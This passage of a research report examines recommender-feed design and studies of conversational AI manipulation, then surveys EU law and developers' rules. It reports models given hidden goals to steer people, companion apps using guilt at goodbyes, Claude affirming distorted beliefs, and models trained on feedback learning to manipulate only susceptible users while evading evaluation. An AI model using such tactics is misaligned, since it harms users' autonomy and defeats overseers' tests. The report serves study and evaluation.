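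Threads, also owned by Meta, planned to let users write requests in posts tagged "dear algo" (BANG Premier, *Instagram to provide users with more control over Reels algorithm*). Under a legal settlement, Instagram began letting American teenagers opt out of the algorithm in December 2026 (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram implements algorithm opt-out for US teens*).

There is little public evidence on how many people use these controls. A writer at Social Media Today predicts that people won't bother with Your Algorithm, but neither that article nor The Next Web's *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (2026) gives usage figures. The Next Web article describes prototypes that would move the controls out of the settings menu, including a pull-down gesture and buttons under each video. In the most popular comments on Mosseri's announcement, people asked instead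 for a feed of the accounts they follow.

There is also little evidence that the controls work. In Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*, a reporter added "snowboarding" and soon saw a clip with that label, though it showed skiing. This suggests that the control can change a feed quickly, but it doesn't show that people end up with feeds they prefer. Milli and colleagues note that even when controls exist, users often struggle to get the recommendations they say they want.

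In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried finer controls by showing 19 people a mock-up based on TikTok. It had sliders to set how much each kind of data should count and a diary of how the user's actions had changed the recommendations. Participants found that the features helped them understand the system, but a mock-up can't show whether the sliders would improve a real feed.

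In *Tasteply*, Choi and Lee (2026) built a working feed for the social network Bluesky. It groups a person's liked posts by situation, such as browsing for fun or researching for work, and lets the person move between the groups on a map. Five researchers tried it for 15 minutes each. One liked being able to see a niche interest only occasionally, while another could barely tell the difference between nearby positions on the map. The idea would suit a viewer who wants clips when tired on a Tuesday and documentaries on Sunday afternoon.

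A viewer might also see "street food" and "instrument making" on a list of topics without learning the most important fact about the push towards clips, which is that the feed favours whatever keeps people watching. Instagram fills in the initial list from past activity, so after twelve weeks of clips, a list built the same way might not include documentaries.

### Signs that the design is failing

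**Survey answers may have adapted.** Viewers who have seen mostly clips may say they want more clips, and a feed that ranks by those answers will supply them. To check, the company can repeat its experiment with the engagement and comparison feeds, measuring survey answers instead of choices. If the engagement group's answers move towards the comparison group's once the engagement group gets balanced offers, its earlier answers partly reflected what the feed was showing.

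**Viewers may never open the controls.** Low use could mean that viewers are content or that they don't know the controls exist. To find out which, the company can put the controls on the opening screen for a random half of viewers. If 30% of that half change something, but only 2% of those who have to search the settings do, contentment doesn't explain the low use. The company also has to check that the changes last and that viewers like the results.

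**Viewers may never see the variety in a ranked list.** Suppose the feed ranks 100 videos for the evening, including 30 documentaries, all below position 60. A viewer who scrolls through 25 videos sees no documentaries. The company should therefore count the videos that reach the screen, not those in the catalogue or the ranked list.

**The business model may reward the wrong version of the recommender.** *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes the usual business model as capturing users' attention to earn advertising revenue. Edelman and colleagues trace how the user's interest gets lost as a wish for meaningful connection is turned into an engagement metric, then a count of daily users, then quarterly revenue. But using better signals doesn't necessarily reduce revenue. Milli and colleagues report that when Piccardi and colleagues demoted hostile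 posts on X in an experiment, likes and shares didn't fall.

The company's release decisions would reveal this problem if it repeatedly rejected versions for reducing watch time even though viewers endorsed them. One safeguard is for the company to state before each test how much watch time it will give up for a given gain in endorsement.

### A specification for the viewer's feed

Suppose the viewer joins on Monday 4 January 2027. The thresholds below are illustrative, and the company would have to defend its own.

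| Part | What the feed does | What prompts a review |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | Ranks videos by the predicted answer to "Do you want to be shown videos like this?" | Answers differ sharply between viewers of this feed and a balanced one |
| Floor | Lets the viewer choose a stopping time, then turns off autoplay and recommendations | The viewer passes that time on more than two nights a week, or reports under seven hours' sleep before work |
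| Documentaries | Gives them at least 30% of the videos that reach the screen each week, and one of the first three places each evening | The share on screen falls below 30% |
| Disclosure | States on the opening screen what the feed ranks by and how the mix has changed, next to a control for changing it | Fewer than half of a sample of viewers can explain what the feed ranks by |
| Re-exposure | Returns to 40% clips and 60% documentaries for six weeks from 29 March 2027 | The viewer's choices or answers change substantially |

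The company asks the viewer about a random sample of videos the next day, when they are no longer deciding whether to watch another. It uses watch time to help predict the answers, but longer sessions, comments and replies earn no points of their own. If the viewer has to override the stopping time, for instance because of a late shift, the feed allows it, but the company asks the next day whether they were glad they did.

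The 30% minimum also keeps the viewer's choices informative. If the feed shows 70% clips and the viewer is equally likely to open either kind of video, clips will make up 70% of choices. If the viewer is 2.25 times as likely to open an offered clip, clips will make up 84%. With almost no documentaries on screen, clips would dominate either way, and the company could hardly distinguish the two cases.

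Before the re-exposure begins, the company asks how much the viewer would like to see more documentaries. It explains the trial, gives documentaries equally prominent places, and keeps a random group of similar viewers on the existing mix for comparison. On 10 May, it asks which mix the viewer wants from then on.

If the viewer goes back to documentaries and wants to keep them, the company raises documentaries' share of the feed. If the viewer still prefers clips after trying both and hearing how the feed works, the company lets them lower the minimum to 10%. It doesn't apply the lower minimum to new viewers with similar histories, because they haven't made that choice, and it offers this viewer another trial a year later.

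## Testing a conversational model for manipulation

A feed influences people through the items it shows them and their order. An AI assistant can also argue, flatter, raise alarms, answer objections and adapt each reply to what the person has just written. An evaluator can test for manipulation by looking for manipulative tactics in the assistant's replies or by measuring how people's beliefs and choices change after they talk to it. These two methods often give conflicting results.

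### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish process harm, which comes from the method of persuasion, from outcome harm, which comes from what the person then believes or does. A model that exploits someone's biases or misrepresents the facts causes process harm because it damages their ability to decide for themselves, whatever they go on to decide. A model can also cause outcome harm without manipulating anyone, for example if it gives someone sound reasons to eat more healthily and they develop an eating disorder.

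El-Sayed and colleagues want developers to pay more attention to process harm, partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. Manipulative tactics appear in the model's text, so a developer can look for them before release. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect these tactics to lead to worse decisions. If they are right, counting tactics would be an easy way to predict harm.

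### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

Some of the same researchers later measured both tactics and outcomes. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they might say whether the police should use live facial recognition. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they compared two invented supplements, such as a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't. After either talking with the model for at least five exchanges or reading information cards, they gave their view again. Finally, they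 could act on that view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

Both versions of the model had a hidden goal of moving the participant towards one option. The "explicit steering" version was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. The "non-explicit steering" version was given no tactics and was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The cards also favoured one option, so the experiments compare a persuasive conversation with one-sided reading, not with balanced advice.

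A belief counted as strengthened if it moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, such as from 60 to 80. It counted as flipped if it crossed the midpoint in the direction of the goal, so a move from 49 to 51 was enough. The table gives the share of eligible participants with each result, calculated from the published counts and odds ratios.

| Result | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
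|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

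In policy and finance, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did. They also led more people to sign petitions and invest their bonuses, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which can make the effects seem larger. In finance, 49% of people strengthened their belief under explicit steering, compared with 17% with the cards. The share was a little under three times as high, while the odds were 4.76 times as high.

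In health, people who talked to the model under non-explicit steering were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than people who read the cards. The model may have been unpersuasive on health. Participants found it repetitive and rated its helpfulness at 2.71 out of 5, compared with 3.90 in finance and 4.25 in policy. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its built-in safeguards on health may have made it stick closely to its instructions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users.

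Results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. But these comparisons pooled people who had talked to the model with people who had read the cards. They show that people in different countries changed their minds and spent their bonuses at different rates, but not where the model itself had the most influence.

### Counting manipulative cues

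To measure process harm, Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt;
- appeals to fear;
- maligning an out-group;
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the participant;
- casting doubt on the participant's own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform;
- false urgency or scarcity.

This automated judge found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. So a model with a goal used some of these tactics even when its instructions didn't mention them.

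In the policy experiments, explicit steering flipped 49% of beliefs, against 46% without the extra instructions, and none of the differences between the two versions was significant. Explicit steering should have worked much better if the cues were what persuaded people. In finance and health, it did change more beliefs on some measures, but the researchers didn't count cues in those conversations, so it's unclear whether the cues were the reason.

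Participants were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings. Fear may put people off, or the model may appeal to fear more often when someone is already resisting. Having the model add an appeal to fear in a random half of conversations would separate these explanations. Some of the associations may also be due to chance, since the researchers tested many and didn't correct for that.

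The judge's errors make the 8.8% figure less certain. The judge was right about 94.8% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set. People didn't agree much with each other either. Experts reviewed a few of the hard cases, and on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they scored 0.15 with the judge and −0.05 with laypeople. False alarms probably don't explain all of the 8.8%, though, because the judge found cues in 1.9% of responses from a model instructed only to help simulated participants decide.

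Simulated participants may not be a reliable substitute for real ones. In simulated conversations, the judge found cues in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Both rates were more than double those with real people.

The list of cues also omits tactics, such as flattery and cherry-picking, that El-Sayed and colleagues had included among their mechanisms of persuasion. A model could therefore score zero even if it persuaded someone by presenting accurate facts from only one side.

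### Hidden goals

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI assistant. A neutral version of the assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden goal of promoting a harmful option, and a third had the same goal plus a set of psychological tactics.

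In the emotional problems, people switched to a harmful option in 12.8% of cases with the neutral assistant, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone, and 41.5% with the hidden goal and tactics. For the financial problems, the results section gives 28.3%, 61.4% and 59.6%, but the abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden goal alone. In both sets of figures, the hidden goal led to many more harmful switches than the neutral assistant. As in the DeepMind policy experiments, giving the model a list of tactics as well as a goal made little difference.

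The effect sizes are hard to compare because the baselines differ. The neutral assistant moved people towards the good option, while Akbulut and colleagues compared their model with cards that pushed in the same direction as the model.

Most participants found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the financial problems, 13.2% of those whose assistant had only a hidden goal mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked, compared with 28.9% of those whose assistant also used the tactics. Tactics may therefore make an influence easier to notice, which could offset any persuasive power they add.

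Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether automated judges can predict how far people's beliefs will move. In their study, PUPPET, 1,035 people in Britain and the United States asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. Some versions of the model had a hidden incentive, either harmful, such as making the user depend on the AI, or benign. Participants rated how far they agreed with a relevant statement before and after the conversation. For someone who asked whether to start investing, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

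The researchers then scored the conversations using prompts from earlier work on detecting manipulation and deception. Of nine scores, only overall persuasiveness correlated significantly with the size of the belief change. The correlation was 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Language models asked to predict the person's second rating from the first rating and the conversation did better, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. But the best model, GPT-4o, was still off by about 14 points on average.

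The detectors may still be good at finding manipulative language, because manipulation and belief change can each occur without the other. A developer who wants to know about both has to measure each one.

In a follow-up, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a model with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the interface highlighted manipulative passages during the conversation, explained the tactics and named the model's incentive. The beliefs of people who saw these labels moved 78% less towards the model's goal than the beliefs of people who didn't.

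This fits the view that manipulation depends on staying hidden. But people also learned from the labels that the assistant was working against them, and most people would discount anything such an adviser said. Another experiment could attach similar labels to an honest assistant. If people ignored its good advice too, the interface would be creating distrust more than helping people recognize manipulation.

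### When facts do the persuading

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports large experiments on what makes a model persuasive about politics. The amount of factual content in its replies mattered more than tailoring them to the individual or using a bigger model. This may be why fear and guilt added so little in the DeepMind policy experiments, since the model may already have been persuading people with information.

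The result complicates definitions that treat facts as a sign of respect for someone's reason. El-Sayed and colleagues define rational persuasion partly as influence through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. A model that supplies dozens of claims can seem to meet that standard if nobody checks whether the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

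Even if every claim were accurate, the model could still be manipulating people. A reader who gets 25 claims in ten minutes can't look them all up, and may be responding to the appearance of expertise. Similarly, El-Sayed and colleagues count arguing in technical terms the listener can't follow as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. The claims may also be one-sided. And on Gorin's account, a model that selects facts only because they persuade could be manipulating people even if each fact is a good reason.

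An evaluator can measure how much of a model's persuasive effect depends on leaving out opposing arguments. Suppose support for a policy averages 60 out of 100. One group talks to a model that gives accurate arguments for the policy, and their average support rises to 75. Another group talks to a model that gives the same arguments plus the strongest ones against, and their average rises to 63. Twelve of the first group's 15 points depended on what their model left out. On Breakey's account, whether that omission is a fault depends on what people had reason to expect.

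### Ordinary conversations

In these experiments, researchers gave the model its goal. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at what happens in ordinary use. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for what they call disempowerment. An assistant disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom reveals what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each. Anthropic gives the rates of severe cases in its summary:

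- **Reality distortion**, about 1 in 1,300 conversations. For instance, Claude confirms a user's belief that relatives and colleagues are secretly watching them.
- **Value judgement distortion**, about 1 in 2,100. Claude declares a partner "toxic" and tells the user to leave, and the user accepts the verdict.
- **Action distortion**, about 1 in 6,000. The user hands over decision after decision, and sends the messages Claude writes word for word.

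Mild cases were far more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

Few of these cases match the usual picture of manipulation. Users asked "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?" and took the answer. Anthropic describes them as giving up their judgement voluntarily while Claude went along with it. In cases of reality distortion, Claude usually agreed with what the user already believed and seldom made things up. A search for the eight manipulative cues could therefore miss many of these cases. Sharma and colleagues also accept that not every request for a script is a problem, because people can defer to an adviser without betraying their own values.

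Some transcripts contained signs that harm had occurred. About 0.048% of transcripts showed someone adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed someone acting against their values. Some people who had sent messages that Claude drafted came back to say "it wasn't me". The percentages are probably too low, because many people who regret a message won't return to tell the assistant.

Users' ratings were a poor warning. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got higher approval than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. But users who had come to believe something false, and seemed to have acted on it, still rated the conversations favourably. A system that learned from those ratings would have the same weakness as the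 final-reward objective, which counts a person's approval even if the system got it by changing them.

The measurements again depend on an automated judge, Claude Opus 4.5. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is loose, because a judge that rated everything mild would meet it for every conversation that humans hadn't rated severe. Small errors also matter when the target is rare. If the judge wrongly found severe reality distortion in 1 in 2,000 harmless conversations, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the reported rate. The initial screening also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would tend to lower the reported rate.

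### Rewarding what keeps users happy

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how popular apps responded when users said goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or a hint that the user was about to miss something. In experiments, replies like these kept people talking longer, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. Goodbyes are useful to an evaluator because the user has just said they want to leave, so the evaluator can compare what they do next with their own decision.

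A model can also learn such tactics without anyone choosing them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate users whose approval they could win that way. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved well with everyone else. Extra safety training and automated filtering helped in some cases, but in others made the manipulation subtler.

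Averages can easily hide this. An evaluator who tests a model on 50 randomly chosen users from such a population has a 36% chance of including no susceptible users.

Later evidence suggests that the pressure also exists outside simulations. The approval ratings for Claude came from real people. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies the reward in training. Its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, but it sometimes preferred replies with more potential for disempowerment. These findings don't show that Claude had learned to target anyone. Severe potential for disempowerment was more common among vulnerable users, but they may also bring riskier problems to the conversation.

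Experiments on people can't easily show how manipulative models affect the most susceptible people, because ethical rules keep those people away from such models. Sabour and colleagues screened out participants at risk of distress, and Shen and colleagues avoided high-stakes topics. Developers can instead simulate vulnerable users, though the DeepMind figures raise doubts about how realistic simulations are, or monitor real conversations after release, when some harm may already have happened.

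### What each test would miss

None of these studies measures manipulation on every definition. The matches below between studies and definitions are approximate, and the researchers don't always describe their work in these terms.

| Study | What it measures | What it would miss or misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues, cue counts | Trickery and pressure, through eight tactics | Flattery and one-sided facts |
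| Akbulut and colleagues, belief and behaviour | Persuasion of any kind | Failed manipulation; it also counts honest persuasion |
| Sabour and colleagues | Hidden influence towards a harmful choice | Open guilt trips, and hidden influence towards a good choice |
| Shen and colleagues | Belief change under hidden incentives, harmful or benign | Pressure that changes what people do but not what they believe |
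| Smith and colleagues | Whether influence survives exposure | Pressure that works even when people see it |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Persuasion and the accuracy of claims | Accurate facts from one side |
| Sharma and colleagues | Damage to accurate belief and authentic choice | Influence spread over many conversations |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Pressure and trickery when users leave | Tactics earlier in the conversation |
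| Williams and colleagues | Manipulation that earns approval | Manipulation that users dislike but give in to |

### A test for the viewer's assistant

Suppose the video company adds an assistant that helps people choose what to watch, but worries that it will manipulate them into watching clips. The company could randomly assign each viewer to a neutral version, a version that openly recommends clips and gives its reasons, or a version that has the same goal and facts but hides the goal.

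If 40% of viewers choose clips with the neutral version, 48% with the open one and 60% with the hidden one, open argument accounts for 8 percentage points and concealment for another 12. The company can then tell the last group about the hidden goal and let them choose again. If the share choosing clips falls to about 48%, the extra influence worked only while viewers didn't know about the goal.

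The company should also report results separately for people who often watch later than they planned, because a few susceptible viewers could account for most of the effect. And it should ask everyone the next day whether they are glad about their choice.

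## Writing a rule against manipulation

A company can use a rough measure of manipulation to compare two versions of its assistant, but a legislator needs a rule clear enough that companies know in advance how to comply and an authority can show when they have broken it.

Sunstein would begin by prohibiting the clearest cases of manipulation, such as particular practices that take people's money or time without their real consent. He compares these to theft. He describes manipulation roughly as trickery that doesn't respect people's capacity for reflective choice, and he argues for a right not to be manipulated. But he doesn't want a general legal ban based on that description, which could be too vague to follow and could cover a lot of harmless behaviour. An approximate definition is enough to prohibit particular practices, because a subscription that takes one click to start and an hour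 on the phone to cancel is objectionable by almost any standard. The drawback is that a list of prohibited practices covers only the tricks that somebody has already noticed.

European law uses both methods. The AI Act has a general ban with demanding conditions, while consumer law also lists specific practices.

### Three kinds of technique

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission published guidelines on it two days later, which are non-binding, as the German regulator notes in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*. They divide the ban into four conditions, all of which must hold:

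- someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it;
- the system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

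"Subliminal" suggests the single-frame advertisements in Colburn's cinema, but the guidelines also include influence when people don't know how it works or how it affects their decisions and opinions. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) recommended a similarly broad definition for the draft law, and Susser and colleagues' account of manipulation as hidden influence is also close. Read literally, the guidelines' definition would cover almost any feed, since few viewers know how the ranking affects them, so the other conditions have to separate the harmful feeds from the rest.

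Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine people's autonomy, typically by exploiting their biases, psychological vulnerabilities or situation. *Recital 29*, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, includes techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. An AI system that used guilt or relentless nagging could therefore qualify. It would also qualify if manipulation is a kind of pressure.

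Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. This is trickery, but the authority doesn't have to find out what anyone at the company believed, which Noggle's 1996 definition would require. The test is closer to Hanna's, which depends on whether the resulting belief is objectively faulty.

Nobody has to intend the manipulation, despite the word "purposefully". According to the guidelines, a system may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because the people who rate its answers approve of them. The law is thus consistent with the view of those philosophers who think a machine can manipulate without a human manipulator. But the guidelines make an exception for manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", if the provider has taken appropriate precautions against significant harm.

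The scope of this exception is unclear. A company running the planning feed could hardly claim it, because that feed chose clips partly to change the viewer's taste. A company running the next-click feed could reasonably claim it, although the viewer's taste changed just as much.

### An impaired decision

Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the available options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. This resembles the view that manipulators interfere with people's response to reasons. Franklin and colleagues list four requirements: comprehension, accurate information, an understanding of the AI's influence, and the absence of manipulation. The last requirement would make the test circular, because an authority would have to identify manipulation before it could find a decision impaired.

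The impairment has to be substantial, and lawful persuasion doesn't count. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that a system may appeal to people's emotions if it is transparent and gives accurate information. Accuracy isn't always enough, though, because the guidelines draw on consumer law, under which the EU's highest court has held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions. The selective summary of sleep research could fail that test, as it fails Breakey's, even if every statement in it were true.

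An authority needs a baseline to show that people took a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", and the Act doesn't specify one. The baseline could be the balanced feed in the company's experiment. The results don't show which viewers would have chosen differently, but the ban protects groups as well as individuals.

Consumer law makes proof easier because an authority has to show only that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it actually did. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the average consumer may be a poor standard for a system that tailors its messages to each person. A chatbot that manipulates only the 2% of users who are susceptible could look harmless by that standard.

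### Significant harm

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. To decide whether it is significant, an authority considers its severity, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are and whether it builds up over time.

In El-Sayed and colleagues' terms, the law bans process harm only when it comes with outcome harm, or is likely to. Most philosophical accounts of manipulation have no such condition. If an AI tutor had told the lie that got the student onto the course she came to love, the ban probably wouldn't apply, because the lie did her no significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum reports a milder example from the guidelines, in which a music service detects listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressive content.

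The guidelines cite the size of the fines, and the extent to which the banned practices interfere with other people's freedom, as grounds for interpreting the ban narrowly. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 5(1)(b) replaces the condition about techniques with one about the people affected. It bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again only if they distort behaviour and make significant harm likely. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans. Rudinow similarly thought that pressure is manipulative when someone aims it at a supposed weakness.

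A borrower who has only ever had bad offers may accept such a loan without complaint. Her acceptance doesn't necessarily make the targeting lawful, because the authority can look at what the loan does to her. Sen and Nussbaum similarly don't treat contentment as proof that someone is doing well. But loneliness, grief and exhaustion are not on the list of protected vulnerabilities, so a system that exploits them falls under the Act only if it meets all the conditions of Article 5(1)(a).

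### What slow change escapes

Franklin and colleagues objected in 2023 that the draft Act covered distorted behaviour but not distorted preferences. A system could change what people want now, and the harmful behaviour might come much later, when it would be hard to trace back to the system. They proposed also banning the material distortion of preferences, but the final text still refers only to behaviour and decisions. The guidelines also mention effects on opinions, beliefs and values, but an authority must still identify a decision and a significant harm.

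The viewer's case would be hard to bring. Their taste shifted over twelve weeks, and there may be no evening on which the feed clearly impaired a decision. By week twelve the viewer opens clips because they like them. If they also sleep well, the push towards clips is probably lawful under this ban, even if the viewer said in week one that they would hate to end up liking clips.

If the viewer is losing two hours of sleep a night, the authority has a better case, since Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time. The authority would still have to show that the ranking probably caused the loss, rather than a new job or a noisy neighbour. A randomised comparison of bedtimes would help, but the company would have to run it or let someone else run it.

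*Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025) raises the same problem for chatbots that people use for therapy or companionship. Over months, a chatbot could reinforce someone's low mood through conversations that each seem insignificant. Krook doubts that the Act will prevent this, although it covers accumulated harm. Its transparency rules may not help, because people can become attached to a chatbot they know to be a machine, and some evidence suggests that labelling it as AI makes them trust it more.

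Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the Act's list of prohibited practices. At that point, the guidelines' readings of "incidental" and "significant" were still untested.

### Deceptive interfaces and a choice of feed

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from using interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The ban doesn't require significant harm. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because its paid blue checkmark misled people about which accounts X had verified.

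Article 25 has a large gap, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains. The rule applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover an online shop that sells only its own goods. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already covers.

The Act has separate rules for recommenders. Platforms must explain the main parameters of their ranking in their terms and conditions, and very large platforms must offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling the user. These rules address the complaint about hidden influence, at least for users who read the terms, but they don't restrict what the default feed optimises for.

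Letting people choose their feed also doesn't necessarily undo earlier changes. A viewer who switches to an unprofiled feed after twelve weeks of clips may keep choosing clips. Similarly, X users' opinions did not detectably move back when Gauthier and colleagues switched off the algorithm.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. It is not yet law, and when it was proposed the European Parliament and the Council had yet to take positions. Most of it would apply only a year after entering into force.

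Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every trader with an online interface. It would also blacklist ten practices. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) lists among them fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. The blacklist is close to Sunstein's method, because an authority would have to show only that the company used a listed practice. The Commission could add new practices to the list without a new law. For certain widespread infringements, it could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

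The proposal deals with compulsive use more directly than the AI Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) report in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the proposed KIDS Act, on children's safety, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 covers autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain interactions with AI. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal also clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision". An authority could then object to a design that distorts a viewer's decision to keep watching at midnight, even though the viewer buys nothing.

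For most of these features, however, companies would only have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. Domínguez de Olazábal, an adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from designs that companies test and profit from. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted such features to be opt-in. Consultation respondents aren't a representative sample, and the figure leaves out those who opposed action.

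An off switch suits people who want to stop, like Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The experiment with binding screen-time limits suggests that it can work if they see it. It does little for viewers whose wants have changed along with their habits, because they have no reason to use it.

The proposal also changes who counts as vulnerable. Alongside disability, age and credulity, it lists a "specific misfortune or circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome its recognition that circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. A recent bereavement might well qualify, but an ordinary lonely evening probably wouldn't, even though a companion app may have the most influence then.

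### What developers tell their models

A developer's own rules can protect users' reasoning without requiring proof of harm. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which the company uses to train Claude, the model should not exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, which is close to Noggle's ideal settings for beliefs and feelings. The constitution also treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is similar to Breakey's sunlight test.

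OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. It counts psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts and selective emphasis as steering. It therefore covers one-sided arguments made up of true statements more explicitly than the constitution's rule on manipulation does.

Google DeepMind uses its Frontier Safety Framework to identify models that need stronger safeguards. In September 2025 the company added a capability level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways reasonably expected to cause severe harm. Because the threshold concerns large-scale harm, a model could regularly manipulate individual users and remain below it.

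Of these rules, the constitution comes closest to addressing changes in what users want. It tells Claude not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's real interest, and it accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. This endorsement test has the usual weakness that months of conversation may also shape the person's reflection. The passages from OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern viewpoints, beliefs and behaviour rather than tastes.

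A developer's rule against manipulation can be stricter than a law because no court has to apply it. But the same developer writes the rule, trains the model on it and usually judges whether the model complies. A rule also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. Anthropic's study of ordinary conversations found that Claude sometimes reinforced users' distorted beliefs.

### The countdown and the lonely chatbot

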